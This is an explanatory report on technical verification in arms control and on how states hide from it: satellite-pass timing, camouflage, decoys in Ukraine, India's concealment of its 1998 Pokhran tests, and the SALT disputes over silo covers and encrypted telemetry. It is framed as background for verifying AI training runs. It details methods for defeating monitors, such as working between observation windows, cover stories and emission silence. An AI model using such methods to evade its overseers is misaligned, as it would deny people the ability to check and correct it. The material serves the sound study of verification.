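# Concealment and deception against technical verification, from missiles to AI training runs

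## What is technical verification, and what counts as hiding from it?

Technical verification is the use of sensors to check whether a state is keeping a promise. To check another government's compliance with an arms agreement, a government can send inspectors, if the other side lets them in, or it can use satellites, radars, radio receivers and seismometers from outside, without permission. Diplomats call these sensors, and the intelligence systems behind them, *national technical means*. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of them to spy on each other's nuclear forces and only later used them to verify treaties, and both had reasons to hide things from them. Governments may face the same problem with artificial intelligence. If they agreed to limit large training runs (the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model), they would need some way to find one that a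 rival had not reported.

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. *Monitoring* is collecting evidence, and *verification* is judging from that evidence whether a state is keeping its commitment. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, gives the reason. Some ambiguity always remains after analysts sort the data and compare sources, and treaty wording does not always make clear what it forbids, so somebody has to decide whether an odd-looking activity matters.

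A dispute over Soviet radar tests in 1973 and 1974 illustrates the difficulty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles and forbade testing non-ABM radars "in an ABM mode". The only written definition of that phrase was one the United States had attached to the treaty on its own. US receivers could pick up Soviet radar pulses and measure them precisely, but according to *The technology of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), American analysts had to study 40 Soviet tests before they could argue for a pattern.

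### Why states came to rely on their own sensors

Inspection would have been more direct, and the Americans asked for it from the start. On 14 June 1946 the US representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over all atomic energy, with the United States giving up its weapons in stages once the controls worked. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that the weapons should be banned first and checks discussed afterward. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* follows this disagreement through the next four decades. American negotiators saw no value in a promise that came without controls, while Soviet negotiators regarded inspection as espionage unless disarmament came with it.

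The Soviet suspicion had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side's reconnaissance aircraft could fly freely over the other's territory. The flights would have eased US officials' fear of a surprise attack. But they would also have given the US Strategic Air Command, which already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces, the accurate target locations it lacked. The US was also somewhat less willing to accept inspection than its record suggests. SIPRI found intrusive monitoring in 20 of 22 US proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones, but warns that both governments often proposed things they expected the other to reject. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

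The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where distant sensors could detect them. It did not ban underground tests, in part because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Satellites offered a way round the refusal. The first successful American photographic mission, part of the CORONA programme, flew in August 1960, a few months after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane. The Soviet Union at first called such satellites illegal, but it dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation, most likely because its leaders saw how useful their own satellites would be.

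The phrase "national technical means of verification" dates from May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls it a euphemism for each country's intelligence systems, chiefly the satellites, which neither government discussed in public. No treaty defined the phrase. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, the American reason was that a full list would expose secret systems, while a partial list might leave the missing ones without legal protection. The Soviet Union did not want to legitimise American listening posts in third countries. President Carter first admitted in 1978 that the United States photographed Soviet territory from space.

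The people who ran the satellites, at the National Reconnaissance Office, had less faith in them than the negotiators did. During the talks, an officer there wrote that the agency's representative should "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence", according to The Space Review.

Inspectors eventually gained access, first under a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe, signed in Stockholm, and then on a larger scale under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties on long-range weapons. Under the last of these, New START, the two sides made eighteen visits a year, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, as Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*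 (2026) reported. The United States now relies mainly on its own sensors again, which, as *After New START* (2026) notes, give less confidence than inspections. The two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's sensors also lapsed, according to European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*. Inspections may return. On 19 November 2026 President Trump did not rule them out for the United States, Russia and China, according to Ведомости's *Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае* (2026).

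### What each sensor measures, and what it misses

SIPRI's 1985 chapter is still a clear guide to the physics, and the physical limits it describes still apply. It used no classified data and presented its estimates as tentative. Some of its numbers are now out of date, especially those that depended on computing power.

A satellite camera records sunlight reflected from the ground. The detail it can record is limited first by diffraction, the spreading of light that comes from using a mirror of limited size. The angle of blur is roughly the wavelength divided by the mirror's diameter. For yellow-green light and a 2.4-metre mirror at an altitude of 200 km, SIPRI puts the blur on the ground at 4.6 cm. Turbulent air and small pointing errors raise the practical figure to 10–15 cm, which is probably fine enough to distinguish makes of car but not to read a number plate. Finding a missile site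 requires much less detail. A resolution of 3 metres is enough to detect one, and 1.5 metres is enough to identify it in general terms.

Sharp pictures cover little ground, however. A camera of that quality would photograph an area only about 800 metres wide, so operators save such shots for places they already suspect. Because the Earth turns underneath, each 90-minute orbit passes 22.5 degrees of longitude further west than the one before, and a single satellite needs several days to cover a whole region. Cloud or polar night can make this take much longer. Even on a clear day, a photograph cannot show what is under a roof, below ground or deep in the sea, or how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone.

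Infrared sensors can detect things that an ordinary camera misses, in two ways. At 0.7 to 1.0 micrometres, just beyond visible red, they record reflected sunlight, which living leaves reflect strongly. Analysts catch a good deal of camouflage this way, because green paint, dying foliage and growing plants look the same in an ordinary photograph but quite different in the near infrared. Between 3 and 14 micrometres, detectors pick up the heat that objects give off, by day or night. The total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 84°C gives off about twice as much as one at room temperature. The longer wavelength blurs the image badly. SIPRI estimated a resolution of 10 metres at best from 200 km, about a hundred times coarser than visible light. An analyst can locate a reactor or a factory from its waste heat, but can't tell from that heat what the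 factory makes.

*Synthetic aperture radar* forms images at night and through cloud because the satellite supplies its own radiation, sending out radio pulses and recording the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, but direction is harder to determine because the beam from a 5-metre antenna spreads over some 10 km of ground. The radar solves this by using the satellite's motion. As the satellite passes, an object stays in the beam for more than a second and returns about 400 echoes, each from a slightly different angle, and a computer combines them as though a single enormous antenna had received them all. In theory, the method can separate objects half an antenna length apart, here 2.5 metres, at any altitude. In 1979 a computer needed 25 hours to process one scene 40 km square, but faster machines have since solved this problem. The images are still hard to read because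 they record shape more than material, show moving objects in the wrong place, and do not show what a building contains.

Signals interception covers radio traffic, radar pulses and *telemetry*, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The US Trident I missile sent 192 channels of telemetry, each sampled 400 times a second. An outsider can use such data to estimate a missile's launch weight and follow how it releases its warheads. But the receiver needs a line of sight, and the curve of the Earth hides roughly the first 100 km of the climb from distant stations. After the United States lost two listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution, several senators argued that it could no longer verify the new SALT II treaty. Interception also yields nothing about a missile that sits in its silo without transmitting, and almost nothing from well-encrypted data.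 Even unencrypted data can be hard to interpret without knowing the scale used. For example, a transmitted value of 50 on a 256-step scale means 51.95 degrees if the scale runs from 50 to 60 degrees.

Seismometers can measure ground motion as small as a billionth of a metre. An explosion pushes outward in all directions at once and sends strong compression waves through the planet's interior. An earthquake releases its energy more slowly, along a fault, and puts a larger share into long waves that travel over the surface. Seismologists can clearly distinguish most explosions from earthquakes by comparing the strength of these two kinds of wave. However, background noise from wind, surf and human activity hides small events. The size of an explosion is also hard to judge. For Saphir, a French test of 120 kilotons in 1965, estimates based on individual station readings ranged from 54 to 2,900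 kilotons.

Acoustic networks detect explosions in air and water, using pressure sensors for very low-frequency sound and underwater microphones. Neither these networks nor seismometers can establish on their own that an explosion was nuclear rather than chemical. Analysts look for radioactive gas or dust to determine that.

### Denial and deception

Every sensor responds to a *signature*, a measurable trace of an activity such as its shape, heat, sound, radio emission or power use. *Denial* keeps a sensor from picking up the signature. *Deception* gives the sensor, or the analyst behind it, something false to see. The common methods are these:

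- Camouflage makes an object resemble its surroundings, as when a crew drapes green netting over a missile launcher in a wood.
- Burial puts it under soil or rock, like a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain.
- Emission silence stops the signals that would give an activity away. A missile can record its test data on tape on board and broadcast nothing.
- Dispersal spreads forces or equipment over many places so that no one place gives the whole away, as when mobile missiles leave their base for scattered sites.
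- A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable tank.
- A cover story gives an innocent explanation for something that others can see. The United States launched its early CORONA spy satellites under the name Discoverer and described them as research flights.

Decoys and cover stories are deception, and the other methods are mostly denial, though painting a bunker to look like a farmhouse involves some of both. The difference matters to a verifier because denial often leaves a gap that somebody notices, while a good deception doesn't. SIPRI recounts that in 1942 Soviet scientists noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from physics journals and that prominent American physicists had dropped out of public view, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

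Most concealment violates no agreement. Armies routinely camouflage vehicles and encrypt radio traffic, and states reserve the right to obstruct spying on matters that no treaty covers. Since 1972, arms treaties have roughly drawn the line at concealment that stops the other side from checking a specific obligation. That line is hard to apply because the same telemetry helps an outsider estimate both a missile's throw-weight (the payload it can carry), which SALT II limited, and its accuracy, which SALT II did not. A state that encrypts all of its telemetry can say, perhaps sincerely, that it is protecting the accuracy data, but the encryption also blocks the throw-weight check.

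### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can miss a real violation, or it can accuse a state that has complied. *Detection probability* is the chance that the verifier finds a violation if one exists. The *false alarm rate* is the share of innocent sites or events that it flags as violations. With the same sensors, a verifier that treats more ambiguous cases as violations will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms.

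The Reagan administration may have made the second mistake when it accused the Soviet Union of conducting nuclear tests above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. A given explosion produces weaker seismic signals at the Nevada test site, where there has been recent tectonic activity, than in the older rock at the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada scale directly to Soviet tests would therefore overestimate their size. A study cited by SIPRI used surface waves, which are less affected by this bias, and found no Soviet test over the limit.

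Missed violations are harder to illustrate, since nobody knows about the ones that stay hidden. In 1968 a US intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. The analysts reasoned that CORONA photographs would have shown any new ones. That inference is only as good as the probability that the photographs would reveal a new complex, and concealment aims to lower that probability.

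In practice, governments have accepted verification that falls short of certainty. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it expected to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Concealment also burdens the violator. The Congressional Research Service notes that a state may have to build or alter facilities to hide a banned weapon, and may become less confident in the weapon's military value, which could deter some governments.

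## How do states hide forces and sites from satellites?

The simplest way to hide from a satellite is to stop work while it passes overhead. A satellite can't linger over a site. Gravity fixes most of its path, so anyone who knows a few numbers about its orbit can calculate when it will next rise above the horizon at a given place. These numbers are hard to keep secret. Thomson noted in *India evaded sypsats?* (1998) that amateurs had been tracking American spy satellites for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches, and by then anyone could download the results.

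### Working between satellite passes

Armed forces use these calculations to warn their sites before satellites pass over. The American warning service is called SATRAN, short for Satellite Reconnaissance Advance Notice. *Space Event Processing*, a 2003 chapter from the US Air University's *Space Primer*, describes how it worked at the time. The Defense Intelligence Agency managed it, and intelligence staff at US Space Command in Colorado ran it day to day. They told each military site when a foreign reconnaissance satellite would pass over, early enough for people to cover equipment or stop what they were doing until it had gone. The Navy produced warnings for its own units and the Marines, and the White Sands missile range calculated overflight times for its users.

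In 2007 the Open Source Center, a US intelligence office that analysed foreign media, found that the Chinese military also knew some key specifications of US imaging satellites. China was steadily taking steps to evade both intelligence and commercial satellites, including camouflage and deception. *China Takes Steps Against Imagery Reconnaissance* (Aftergood 2008) disclosed the study. The study relied largely on Chinese media, which are probably better evidence of what the army wanted its soldiers to practise than of how well they did it.

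Thomson's note gives a rare public example of how much time a state has between satellite passes. He calculated when five US satellites could observe India's nuclear test site at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, over six days in May 1998. Three of the satellites carried optical and infrared cameras, and two carried radar. On 10 May they made thirteen passes of 7 to 17 minutes each, giving just under three hours of possible observation. The passes came in clusters, usually leaving two gaps a day of three to almost eight hours. Every daylight pass by a camera satellite fell between about 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. local time.

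More satellites shorten these gaps. The Pokhran satellites averaged 2.6 passes a day each, so a hundred of them would make 260 passes a day, or one every five and a half minutes if evenly spaced. Real constellations leave longer gaps, because their orbits bunch up and a satellite above one site may be photographing another. But constellations have grown a great deal, and the Pentagon counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, with optical, radar and radio-frequency sensors, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). The US National Reconnaissance Office is spreading its satellites over many orbits, partly to stop adversaries from timing their activity around passes, according to New Space Economy.

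Defense One's *US Forces Can’t Hide from Ubiquitous Satellites. They Need to Fool Them* argues that timing activity around satellite passes is now nearly useless. That seems right for anything that takes hours in the open under a clear sky. It's less clear for short jobs at night or under cloud, when only some satellites can image the ground. A pass also helps the verifier only if someone looks at the image.

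### Camouflage, movement and burial

To hide from modern sensors, camouflage has to match its background in infrared and radar as well as in visible light. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article in the electronic warfare trade magazine JED, reports that manufacturers now sell nets designed to reduce visible, heat and radar signatures together. BAE Systems has also built tank armour panels that heat or cool to change how the tank looks to a thermal camera. Most of the article's claims come from firms that sell these products, and it gives no independent test results.

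Verifiers can counter camouflage by observing in more wavelength bands. Hyperspectral sensors split light into many narrow bands and can identify materials by their chemistry. Defense One suggests that they could, in principle, make the camouflage canopy itself conspicuous.

Good camouflage also limits what the equipment under it can do. A launcher has to come out from under its net to drive, and radars and radios have to transmit to be useful. Eric Herron of the British firm Roke told JED that NATO forces must learn to transmit as little as possible and send only critical messages. He added that armies that were good at radio silence in the Cold War had let the skill fade.

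States also hide vehicles by moving them, since a photograph goes out of date when the vehicle in it drives off. An analyst comparing pictures from two days may count the same launcher twice or miss it both times. A CIA report from about 1970 expressed high confidence that the United States would notice a large Soviet deployment of mobile missiles, but low confidence that it could locate and accurately count them. Noticing the deployment may be enough to verify a ban on mobile missiles, but verifying a numerical limit, such as 200, requires counting them.

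An essay by an analyst named Katz, since declassified by the NRO (the National Reconnaissance Office), records the CIA's judgement. Katz thought his colleagues were too confident about Soviet concealment, and to unsettle them he described a missile hidden in an ordinary factory. Light manufacturing buildings look alike everywhere. An image interpreter can recognise an aluminium plant from its shape, but can't tell whether a plain rectangular shed contains toys, batteries or something else. Katz argued that if the Soviets dug a launch hole inside such a shed at night and kept up normal activity around it by day, US satellite images would show nothing odd, and he imagined the Soviets doing this 500 times.

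Katz's audiences usually replied with an argument from probability. If each of 500 hidden missiles has only a 1% chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 500 stay hidden is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Katz answered that the chances are not independent, because a state that has learned to hide one missile gets better at hiding the next. That is a fair objection, but the dependence also hurts the hider. Five hundred sites built to one design share its flaws, and an analyst who finds one knows what to look for at the other 499.

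Burial hides an object from optical view, so the verifier has to look for signs around it. Digging leaves earth to dispose of, and a working site needs entrances, power and people. Digging is the most exposed stage, so a state that did it years earlier for another reason has an advantage. Katz wanted better spies and more defectors because a photograph comes too late to reveal a plan. He also doubted that Washington could act on what they reported, since he saw no way for it to use a defector's information about a building that the treaty gave no right to inspect.

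Russia has recently moved bombers between airbases. *Russia redeploys dozens of Tu-22M3, Tu-95MS bombers between airbases* (Turko, 2025) presents the transfers as an attempt to mislead Ukrainian intelligence. Yet satellite images from 26 May 2025 showed 40 Tu-22M3 and 11 Tu-95MS bombers at the Arctic base of Olenya, also known as Olenegorsk. Ukrainian drones attacked the base six days later.

Russia has also parked military aircraft at civilian airports. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia hides military aircraft at civilian airports* (2026) reports that journalists found at least four Tu-160 bombers at Zhukovsky, near Moscow. Images from different dates showed that some of the aircraft there regularly changed position, although some observers had thought part of the fleet were museum pieces. At Petrozavodsk, in the north-west, ground crews had cleared snow from the runway for fighters. The Russian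 map service Yandex had blurred parts of Zhukovsky, which was itself a visible sign of secrecy.

### Decoys in the Russia-Ukraine war

In war, a decoy is usually meant to make the enemy use a missile on it, or at least spend time checking it. In arms control, a decoy could lead a verifier to an empty site, which would make the verifier's next accusation harder to believe. Decoys are attractive because a convincing shell costs much less than a working weapon. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), citing Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, reports that drones have made decoys more useful in Ukraine, since large equipment is now difficult to hide from constant observation.

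The crudest decoys of this war were pictures of aircraft that Russian crews painted on the ground at air bases. The War Zone observed that even limited high-resolution commercial imagery was enough to tell a painted bomber from a real one. Africk, in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, also found them easy to spot, and suggested that they were meant to fool attack drones that recognise aircraft shapes with basic cameras. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, gave the same explanation in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*.

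The paintings were seriously tested on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched drones from inside Russia at five air bases. Four of the attacks reached their targets. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), these were first-person-view drones, which a pilot can steer by live video. Africk's *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* reports that they struck real aircraft and that Janes analysts identified 22 as damaged or destroyed. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* puts the number destroyed at about a dozen. But the drones also targeted two A-50 radar planes that were missing parts and couldn't fly. Worn-out aircraft may make better decoys than paint, even if nobody left them there for that purpose.

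After the attack, Russia began putting dummy aircraft where the burnt ones had stood, according to Ukrainian security sources quoted in Vialko's *Russia hides airfield losses with decoy aircraft*. An image from 2 June showed a burnt-out Tu-95, and one from 4 June showed an apparently intact aircraft. Ukraine had an obvious interest in telling this story, but comparing the images is a sound way to detect a decoy, because a destroyed bomber can't be repaired in two days. Someone who saw only the second image might have taken the decoy for a real aircraft.

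Ukraine's decoys have had some success at drawing fire. In January 2026 Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, released video of a strike on what looked like an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield. SOFX reports that observers soon noticed the misshapen air intakes and drooping wings, but disagreed about whether the target was a purpose-built copy or an old airframe. Rubicon called it a mock-up for training technicians. Either the crew was fooled and made an excuse afterwards, or it knowingly hit a dummy. Ukrainian units make some decoys from junk and buy others from small workshops, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

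Newer decoys are meant to imitate more than shape. In November 2026 *The Daily Telegraph* identified Gauss, a Chinese company, as the manufacturer of inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers on sale to Russian buyers. According to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, some of the aircraft cost only several hundred dollars, and the company advertises models that also give off heat and radar signatures. If these work, an analyst could not expose one by switching from a camera to a thermal sensor, and would have to watch whether it ever moves or receives fuel. But the evidence for the extra signatures is the company's own advertising. The scale of the trade is also uncertain, because the customs code under which Russia imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China also covers camping equipment.

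Other tricks target software. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Russian troops have painted trucks with zebra stripes that may prevent a drone's image-recognition program from recognising them, though a person still can easily. They have also put uniformed mannequins beside imitation machine guns along supply roads. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes that nobody has reliable data on whether this works.

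In publicly known cases, decoys have done badly against people comparing detailed images over several days, and somewhat better against a single look from a drone. These cases are a biased sample, because a decoy becomes public mostly when somebody recognises it, and neither army has much reason to publicise the ones that fooled it.

### Cover stories, and India's nuclear tests of 1998

A cover story works because a satellite image shows what people are doing but rarely why. India used a cover story along with most of the other methods to hide its preparations for the nuclear tests of May 1998. The tests surprised the United States even though American satellites were watching the site.

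The preparations drew heavily on what India had learned when the United States detected an earlier planned test. In December 1995, US analysts saw signs of a coming test at Pokhran in satellite images, and Ambassador Frank Wisner demanded that India stop. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) reports that when Indian officials asked why he expected a test, he showed them the images. India suspended the work, but the images had shown it which movements of vehicles and equipment gave it away.

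In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", formed a government. Preparations began on 20 March, before any order to test, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*. On 9 April Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told his scientists to fix a date. The heaviest digging was already done, since the two deep shafts dated from 1981–82, Suman reports in *Money Over Matter*, citing an interview with the official who directed the site.

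Army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy machines to the same parking spots by dawn, so that pictures from successive days would match. They shaped piles of sand to resemble the local dunes and replaced the plants over buried cables. They also covered the shafts with netting, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive points out was risky because a shaft that had stood open for almost two decades would now look different. Clark adds that visiting scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore military fatigues at the site to pass for maintenance troops, and that radio operators used code words. Very few people in the government knew, and even the defence minister did not.

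Some accounts say India also timed its tests for the weather. CIA Director George Tenet told lawmakers that it had picked the sandstorm season, when blowing sand blocks cameras' view and covers tyre tracks, according to Associated Press (1998). Daytime heat also hides warm machinery from infrared sensors. Geospatial World suggests that the cold desert nights of December may explain why satellites had caught the activity in 1995. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, attributes the date to scheduling. The scientists needed 30 days to prepare, the president would be abroad until 10 May, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission could not miss his daughter's wedding on 27 April without attracting attention. They settled on 11 May as the earliest practical day, so India may have benefited from the sandstorms without planning to.

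The hour of the test is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The test took place at about 3.45 p.m. local time, near the middle of a 4.3-hour gap in Thomson's table, which left two and a half hours to tidy up before the next radar satellite arrived. But the engineers had sealed the last shaft at 7.30 a.m. for a test planned at around nine, which was also in a gap. Since the long gaps took up about half of each day, both times could have fallen in gaps by chance. There is better evidence that the engineers used the gaps during the weeks of preparation, as US officials told the Associated Press they believed.

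The satellites did record signs of the test. On 8 May one photographed bulldozers near the site, according to Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which summarises American newspaper reports. Early on 11 May another image showed workers removing fences. Accounts differ on what happened next, but in both, India tested before anyone senior looked at the evidence. In Rediff's account, an analyst saw the picture shortly after 3 a.m. in Washington, about three hours before the explosion, and waited nearly five hours for experienced officers to review it. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* reported that the satellite collected clear evidence around midnight, but the responsible analysts were off duty because the earlier pictures had looked routine.

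Clark also describes a diversion meant to draw US satellites to Chandipur, on the other side of the country. India supposedly prepared a minor air-defence missile test there and moved in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the Agni ballistic missile. Clark cites an Indian newspaper story from four days after the explosions. The head of the official US review, who had seen classified evidence, said at the time that he would not give the report much credence, so the diversion is probably best treated as unproven.

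### What the official review concluded

That reviewer was David Jeremiah, a retired admiral whom Tenet asked to investigate. His report was still classified in 2006, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006). The public account comes mainly from a list of recommendations and his news conference on 2 June 1998, whose transcript the CIA (1998) published.

Jeremiah put most weight on American assumptions about India. Officials and analysts expected the BJP to drop its election promises, as Western parties often do, rather than give up the economic benefits of restraint. Indian diplomats encouraged this belief by describing a long policy review. A CIA paper of 13 April, which Richelson obtained, accordingly suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. To analysts who expected no change, bulldozers at a test range looked like more of the activity that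 had gone on there since the early 1990s.

Jeremiah also found that the agencies collected more pictures than they could examine, and left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". One analyst regularly covered the site. When Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the problem for about five days, they could piece together signs of a test, but they already knew it had happened. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) describes the coverage of Pokhran as regular but not constant, and notes that it is easier to justify paying for satellites than for people to study the results.

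When asked how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". He credited India with "an effective denial activity" and accepted that the 1995 protest had done the United States some harm, although he thought it had probably prevented a test at the time. He mostly recommended changes to people and organisation, including outside experts to challenge the analysts' assumptions, better coordination between the agencies that run different sensors, and more capacity to read images. He did not think a warning would have stopped India in 1998. A review after India's first test, in 1974, had blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies, and Richelson calls the two sets of findings strikingly similar.

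Clark draws two lessons for analysts. They should be suspicious of a source that the other side knows well, as India knew US imagery after 1995. And when a government gives an assurance, they should start looking for evidence of the opposite. The first lesson is useful to any verifier. The second is harder to apply, because governments that keep their promises give assurances too. An assurance is a good reason to look again, but treating it as evidence of a violation would produce many false alarms.

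### What concealment does to the work

The cover story at Pokhran made extra work for the engineers. By day the regiment behaved like an ordinary unit in the field, with drills, cricket matches and Sunday brunches. By night it did the real work, then restored the small dunes before sunrise. It kept up this round-the-clock routine for almost two months, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *SHAKTI 98*. Secrecy confined the project to the hours of darkness and limited how many people could know its purpose.

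Each method makes the hider's own work harder. Missiles under nets are slower to use, scattered aircraft need fuel and ground crews in more places, and units that keep radio silence are harder to command. Stopping work when satellites pass overhead takes up more time as their number grows. A crew could stop for each of thirteen passes a day and still have long working periods, but with a pass every five or six minutes, it would barely have uncovered its machines before it had to cover them again. The crew would then have to work under a roof or risk being photographed.

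How long a state has to keep the secret also matters. India had to hide its test preparations for only about seven weeks, used deep shafts that already existed, and announced the tests itself afterwards. A state with a banned missile force would have to hide it for as long as it kept the missiles, including whenever it moved, repaired or practised with them.

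## What do arms-control treaties say about concealment?

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other with their own sensors, known as national technical means of verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by them. These promises appear in Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, and in Article V of the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which *1972 SALT I* (1972) gives in full.

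The ban on interference protects surveillance systems from attack, jamming or blinding, as long as their owner operates them in line with international law. This includes satellites in orbit but excludes spy planes over the other country. In 1975, American officials investigated a possible breach because it seemed that somebody in the Soviet Union might have blinded US satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that several large fires along broken natural gas pipelines were the cause, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

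The ban on concealment was much harder to apply, since the negotiators left its two most important words undefined.

### What "deliberate" and "impede" left open

A cover over a missile silo keeps out snow and also blocks the view from satellites. To call it deliberate concealment, the other government has to make a claim about the builders' motives, which sensors cannot detect. The word "impede" was also unclear, because the treaty text did not specify whether it included delay. A shelter that stays up for two weeks delays a measurement of the silo without preventing it.

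In both agreements, the ban on concealment required no changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. This exemption probably made the ban easier to agree to, but it favoured whichever side already did more of its work under cover. Neither agreement specified what should happen if an old practice grew.

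Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the SALT I talks and later handled compliance disputes for the United States, thought the vagueness was an advantage. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that a precise definition would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it. It might also have forced the United States to say exactly which data it needed, revealing how its intelligence worked. But the vagueness also meant that the text alone could rarely settle an argument.

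The two governments argued instead in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. American intelligence and policy staff studied each suspicious activity, and the president decided whether to raise it. Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. Most of the public detail comes from a State Department report of July 1979, a month after President Carter signed SALT II. His administration wanted the Senate to approve that treaty, so it had a reason to present the old disputes as resolved. But the report also includes facts that were awkward for the United States, especially about its own missile silos.

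### Covers over missile silos

From 1962 to 1972, American crews put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet (about 28 or 65 square metres) over Minuteman missile silos while they built or modernised them. In 1973, the year after the agreements, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

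Soviet negotiators said the shelters amounted to deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters only kept the weather out. Graybeal called this the one real and legitimate Soviet complaint, and the Soviets do seem to have had a good case. The exemption protected practices current in 1972, but the new shelters came later and were four to nine times larger. Soviet analysts could see only the roofs, so they could not tell why the Americans had built them.

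In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets answered that the smaller shelters still impeded verification. In November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979 but still maintained that they had been legal.

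During 1974 the Americans noticed a substantial increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes. It did not prevent them from checking compliance with the agreements, but they told the Soviets they were worried about what would happen if it kept growing. By early 1975 US analysts judged that the concealment was no longer expanding, though the State Department did not claim that it had stopped.

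A simpler case followed in early 1977, when US satellites photographed a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range. Soviet crews were converting the silo. The Interim Agreement forbade any significant increase in a silo's dimensions, and nobody could measure them through the net. Soviet officials said the agreement did not apply to this activity, but they later removed the net.

In both silo disputes the accused side gave way without admitting fault, which was perhaps easier in private. The negotiators then wrote the result into SALT II. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reprints the understandings attached to that treaty. One defines deliberate concealment as deliberate measures to hinder or impede verification, so a deliberate measure would count even if it only hindered verification. Another bans any shelter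 over a silo if it impedes verification, and does not mention intent. After the arguments over Minuteman, neither side could justify such a shelter as protection from the weather.

### Encrypted telemetry

Missile tests caused a longer dispute. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. Once testing had established its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight, none of these could change by more than 5%. A camera might show that a missile was longer but could not measure a small change in throw-weight. The United States relied heavily on telemetry for that, and the Soviets had begun to encrypt it.

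American negotiators first asked for a ban on encoding test data but didn't get it, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. They then tried to establish that encryption could at least sometimes break the rule on concealment. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) described his talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 22 December. Gromyko seemed ready to accept a ban on denying telemetry when doing so impeded verification. But he had not acknowledged that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, and the Soviets had been claiming that telemetry was irrelevant to it.

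The next day Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Gromyko that the encoding the Soviets had used on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance (1978), *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" him, which was a weak basis for a treaty obligation. The same month, Soviet crews had fired an SS-18, their heaviest missile, and encrypted its data, as *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported.

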